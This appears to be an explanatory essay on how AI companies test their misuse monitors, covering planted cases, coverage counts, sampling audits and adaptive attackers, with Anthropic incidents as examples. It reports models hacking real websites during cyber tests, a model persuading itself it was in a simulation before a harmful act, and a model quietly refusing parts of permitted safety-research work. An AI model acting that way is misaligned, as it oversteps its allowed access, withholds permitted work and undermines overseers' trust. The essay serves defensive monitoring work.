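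The Next Web, ai.rud.is and the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) all describe the gap, but none explains how Anthropic found it. In the month the gap closed, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

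Anthropic has since corrected its February risk report, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist, which thezvi considers the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have beaten the filters, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had found a route with no filter.

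Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes controls the company is building to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address the same kind of mistake, but in the company's own use of its models.

### Planting known misuse

The most direct check is to send known misuse through the live system from accounts that look like any customer's. The team records whether an alarm goes off and how long it takes to reach a person. The analysts shouldn't know which alerts are tests, or they may handle them faster than real ones. Somebody else has to keep a list of the tests so that the team can exclude them from the misuse statistics.

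Suppose a company plants 200 cases and follows each one through the system.

| Stage | Cases left | Share that got through this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Team sends the case | 200 | – |
| Case reaches the monitor | 180 | 90% |
| Monitor flags it | 162 | 90% |
| Second check keeps the flag | 97 | 60% |
| Analyst opens the alert within a day | 92 | 95% |

Only 46 per cent of the planted cases reached a person within a day, although the company could truthfully say that its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent. With 200 cases, the true figure for those reaching a person within a day could be between about 39 and 53 per cent. A test of the monitor alone would miss the 20 cases that never reached it.

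A team can easily test one part of its monitoring and describe the result as if it covered the whole. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, three days after publication to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of an internal monitoring system, not the full system. A second check can also discard many true positives. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models in two stages, and according to thezvi, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives in two cases.

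That may still be worthwhile. For a provider with 100,000 false alerts a day, the same reduction would leave about 540. thezvi argues that the losses are probably tolerable if they are roughly random, since someone who misbehaves repeatedly will get caught eventually. They are much more serious if the second check always discards the same kind of case. A team can test for this by planting several examples of each kind of misuse and comparing how often the second check discards each kind.

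The test should measure delay from the moment the team sends the harmful request, not from the first alert. Otherwise Anthropic's 90 minutes would look like a complete success. The acceptable delay depends on the harm. If alerts typically reach an analyst after 40 minutes, the company can still ban a fraudster that afternoon, but the analyst would be too late to stop the invoice theft, in which the files left eight seconds after the manager's request.

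If a team runs only a large test every few months, a silent failure can last until the next one. A small daily test finds most of these failures sooner. Each morning, the team sends one blatant case through every route into the system and treats a missing alarm as it would an outage. The case has to be blatant because if the monitor normally catches only 90 per cent of cases like it, an alarm will be missing about every ten days and people will stop reacting to missing alarms.

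Planted cases test only for known kinds of misuse, and only on routes that somebody has listed. A daily test would have exposed Anthropic's gap within a day, but only if the list had included the contractor platforms.

### Comparing two counts

A coverage check can find a route that the team forgot to monitor. The team uses billing records or server logs to count the conversations that its models handled, then compares that count with the number that the monitor scored. The first count has to come from outside the monitoring system, or the same mistake could remove a conversation from both counts.

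Here is an invented day at the provider with 10 million conversations.

| Route | Conversations handled | Conversations scored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and apps | 7,000,000 | 6,998,000 | 99.97% |
| API | 2,880,000 | 2,878,000 | 99.93% |
| Contractor platform | 120,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,876,000 | 98.8% |

The gap was 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. A manager who saw only the total of 98.8 per cent on a dashboard might attribute the rest to timeouts, so the team needs to break the count down by route, and preferably also by model version and customer type.

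This check works only if the monitor records every score, including the low ones. If it records only flags, the team can't tell whether a route with no records has no misuse or isn't being monitored.

Teams will exempt some traffic on purpose, for example because safety testers need to see how a model behaves without filters. Each exemption should have an owner and an end date. Someone then has to renew it to keep it in place, and may notice if it covers far more people than intended.

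Scores can be meaningless even when the counts match. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the lowest score was recorded whenever the faulty judge hit its output limit, so coverage would have been 100 per cent. The team should also compare the distribution of scores with the previous week's, because a sudden increase in the lowest scores is a likely sign of a fault.

Low coverage can also be deliberate, because monitoring costs money. ai.rud.is lists the share of traffic that Anthropic's monitors read when the company's own staff and software use its models. (A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent, and extended thinking is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.)

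| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | All |
| Other answers with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have a serious effect, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

Sampling works reasonably well for finding frequent behaviour but poorly for finding a single incident. If the harmful part of a run consists of ten requests and the monitor reads 0.2 per cent of all requests at random, it has about a 2 per cent chance of reading at least one of the ten.

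Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. During cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models, the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, according to thezvi, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that the earliest incident was in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

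By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. Beyond its complaint about coverage, the letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. I think that fairly describes what happened, although a 0.2 per cent sample would probably have caught one if the incidents had been more frequent.

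### Reading what the monitor didn't flag

To estimate how much real misuse the monitor misses, people have to read conversations that raised no alarm, because neither planted cases nor coverage checks can show this. Estimating it is difficult because misuse is so rare.

Suppose the provider with 10 million daily conversations has a monitor that has silently failed, so all 100 harmful conversations, or one in 100,000, go unflagged. If the team reads 10,000 unflagged conversations picked at random, the chance that it finds no harmful ones is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

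If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, which is thirty times the true rate. That bound allows for up to 3,000 harmful conversations in a day's traffic, when there are really 100.

If the monitor instead works and misses only ten of the 100 cases, the audit would find nothing 99 times in 100, and the upper bound would be the same. So 10,000 careful reviews can't distinguish a monitor that catches 90 per cent of misuse from one that catches none. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case with the broken monitor, the team would have to read about 300,000 conversations, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

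A better plan is to read more of the conversations that scored just below the alert threshold, where missed misuse is likely to be concentrated. Suppose the working monitor leaves 9.9 million conversations unflagged and misses ten cases of misuse. Eight of those cases are among the 50,000 conversations with middling scores, and the other two are among the 9.85 million with low scores.

| How the team spends 10,000 reviews | Chance of finding at least one missed case |
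|---|---|
| All at random | 1% |
| 9,000 from the middling scores, 1,000 from the low ones | 80% |

The team can't simply add up what it finds, because it has read 18 per cent of one group and almost none of the other. It has to scale each group separately:

estimated missed cases = total, over all groups, of (conversations in group × harmful cases found / conversations reviewed)

If the reviewers find two harmful cases among the 9,000 and none among the 1,000, the estimate is 50,000 × 2 / 9,000, or about 11 missed cases. One day's estimate is very rough, since the reviewers could find two cases whether the middling group held two missed cases or about 40. A week of such audits would find about ten cases, enough to make the estimate accurate to within roughly a factor of two.

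This assumes that the monitor gives missed misuse higher scores than ordinary conversations. Reviewing 1,000 low-scoring conversations tests that assumption poorly, because finding no misuse among them still leaves an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, or nearly 30,000 conversations in that group. The purely random audit had a tighter bound, so sampling by score gives a weaker guarantee if the scores are uninformative, although it improves the estimate if they are informative.

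Sampling conversations with middling scores may well not find the misuse that the monitor missed. A request sent to distill a model usually looks like an innocent coding question, and a fragment of a larger attack may score close to zero. Reviewers would also pass many of these as harmless, because nothing in the conversation shows otherwise. And if the monitor has failed by giving everything the lowest score, there are no middling scores to sample.

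A team can also have a stronger model do the reading, as Anthropic did with its contractors' messages. The model can check everything, but the audit then depends on its recall. By reading the 62 flagged transcripts, the team could learn how many of Sonnet 5's alarms were false, but not what it had missed. To find that out, the team would have to plant known cases among the transcripts or have people read a sample of those the model had cleared.

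### Attackers who adapt

Audits and planted cases show how well a monitor works on current traffic, but people trying to evade it will change their methods when they fail. Anthropic says that sophisticated and persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards and try to evade detection.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts gains from trying again. If a monitor has a 95 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is about 92 per cent. The 47 or so failures also leave the provider plenty of evidence, so it is very important to link attempts across accounts. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts and leave less evidence.

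Tests in which the attackers could adapt have usually found weaknesses that the original evaluation missed. The testers who spent two months on the stateful monitor found several weaknesses that led to changes in its design. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

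An outsider spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found none as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi at first took this as good news but changed his mind, because it meant that Anthropic was running the system with worse problems than the outsider had found. The company acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It left the details out of the public version of its report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models.

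Outsiders often do better than a company's own testers. thezvi reads Anthropic's report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic says it wants its internal testers to find more potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The trust that oversees the company can request an outside review of its risk reports, but The Next Web says the trust has not done so.

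A published detection rate is best read as an upper limit on what the monitor would achieve against a determined attacker. The rate is more informative if the testers could see the monitor's responses, had weeks to test it, and didn't work for the company that built it. It also needs a test date, because attackers will have had time to learn since the test.

### Models that notice a test

Planted cases can also mislead if the model recognises them as tests and refuses them, because the team then learns little about whether the monitor would have caught a harmful answer. Rao and colleagues point out that some models have been able to detect evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

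A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Claude Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

It is also hard to spot a model that quietly does less than it could. In one of Anthropic's safety experiments, Claude was willing to improve known kinds of training data that make a model misbehave, but not to invent new ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered these partial refusals only three days later, when somebody reviewed the notebooks by hand.

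### Holding back a release

A company that doubts its filters can delay the product they are supposed to protect. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 after pre-release tests showed a large advance in hacking ability. ai.rud.is reports that the company held the model back from general release until the safeguards were ready for Fable 5, the same model with broader blocking filters. Mythos 5 itself stayed available by invitation only.

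Such a delay is expensive for a company that makes its money from new models, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement in a risk report. It also makes measurement more important, because someone has to decide when the filters are good enough. If that decision is based on a fixed set of known attacks, the filters could pass because their developers trained them on similar ones. A more convincing test would give outside attackers several weeks with the new filters and count how many of their successful attacks raised an alarm that reached a person in time to act.
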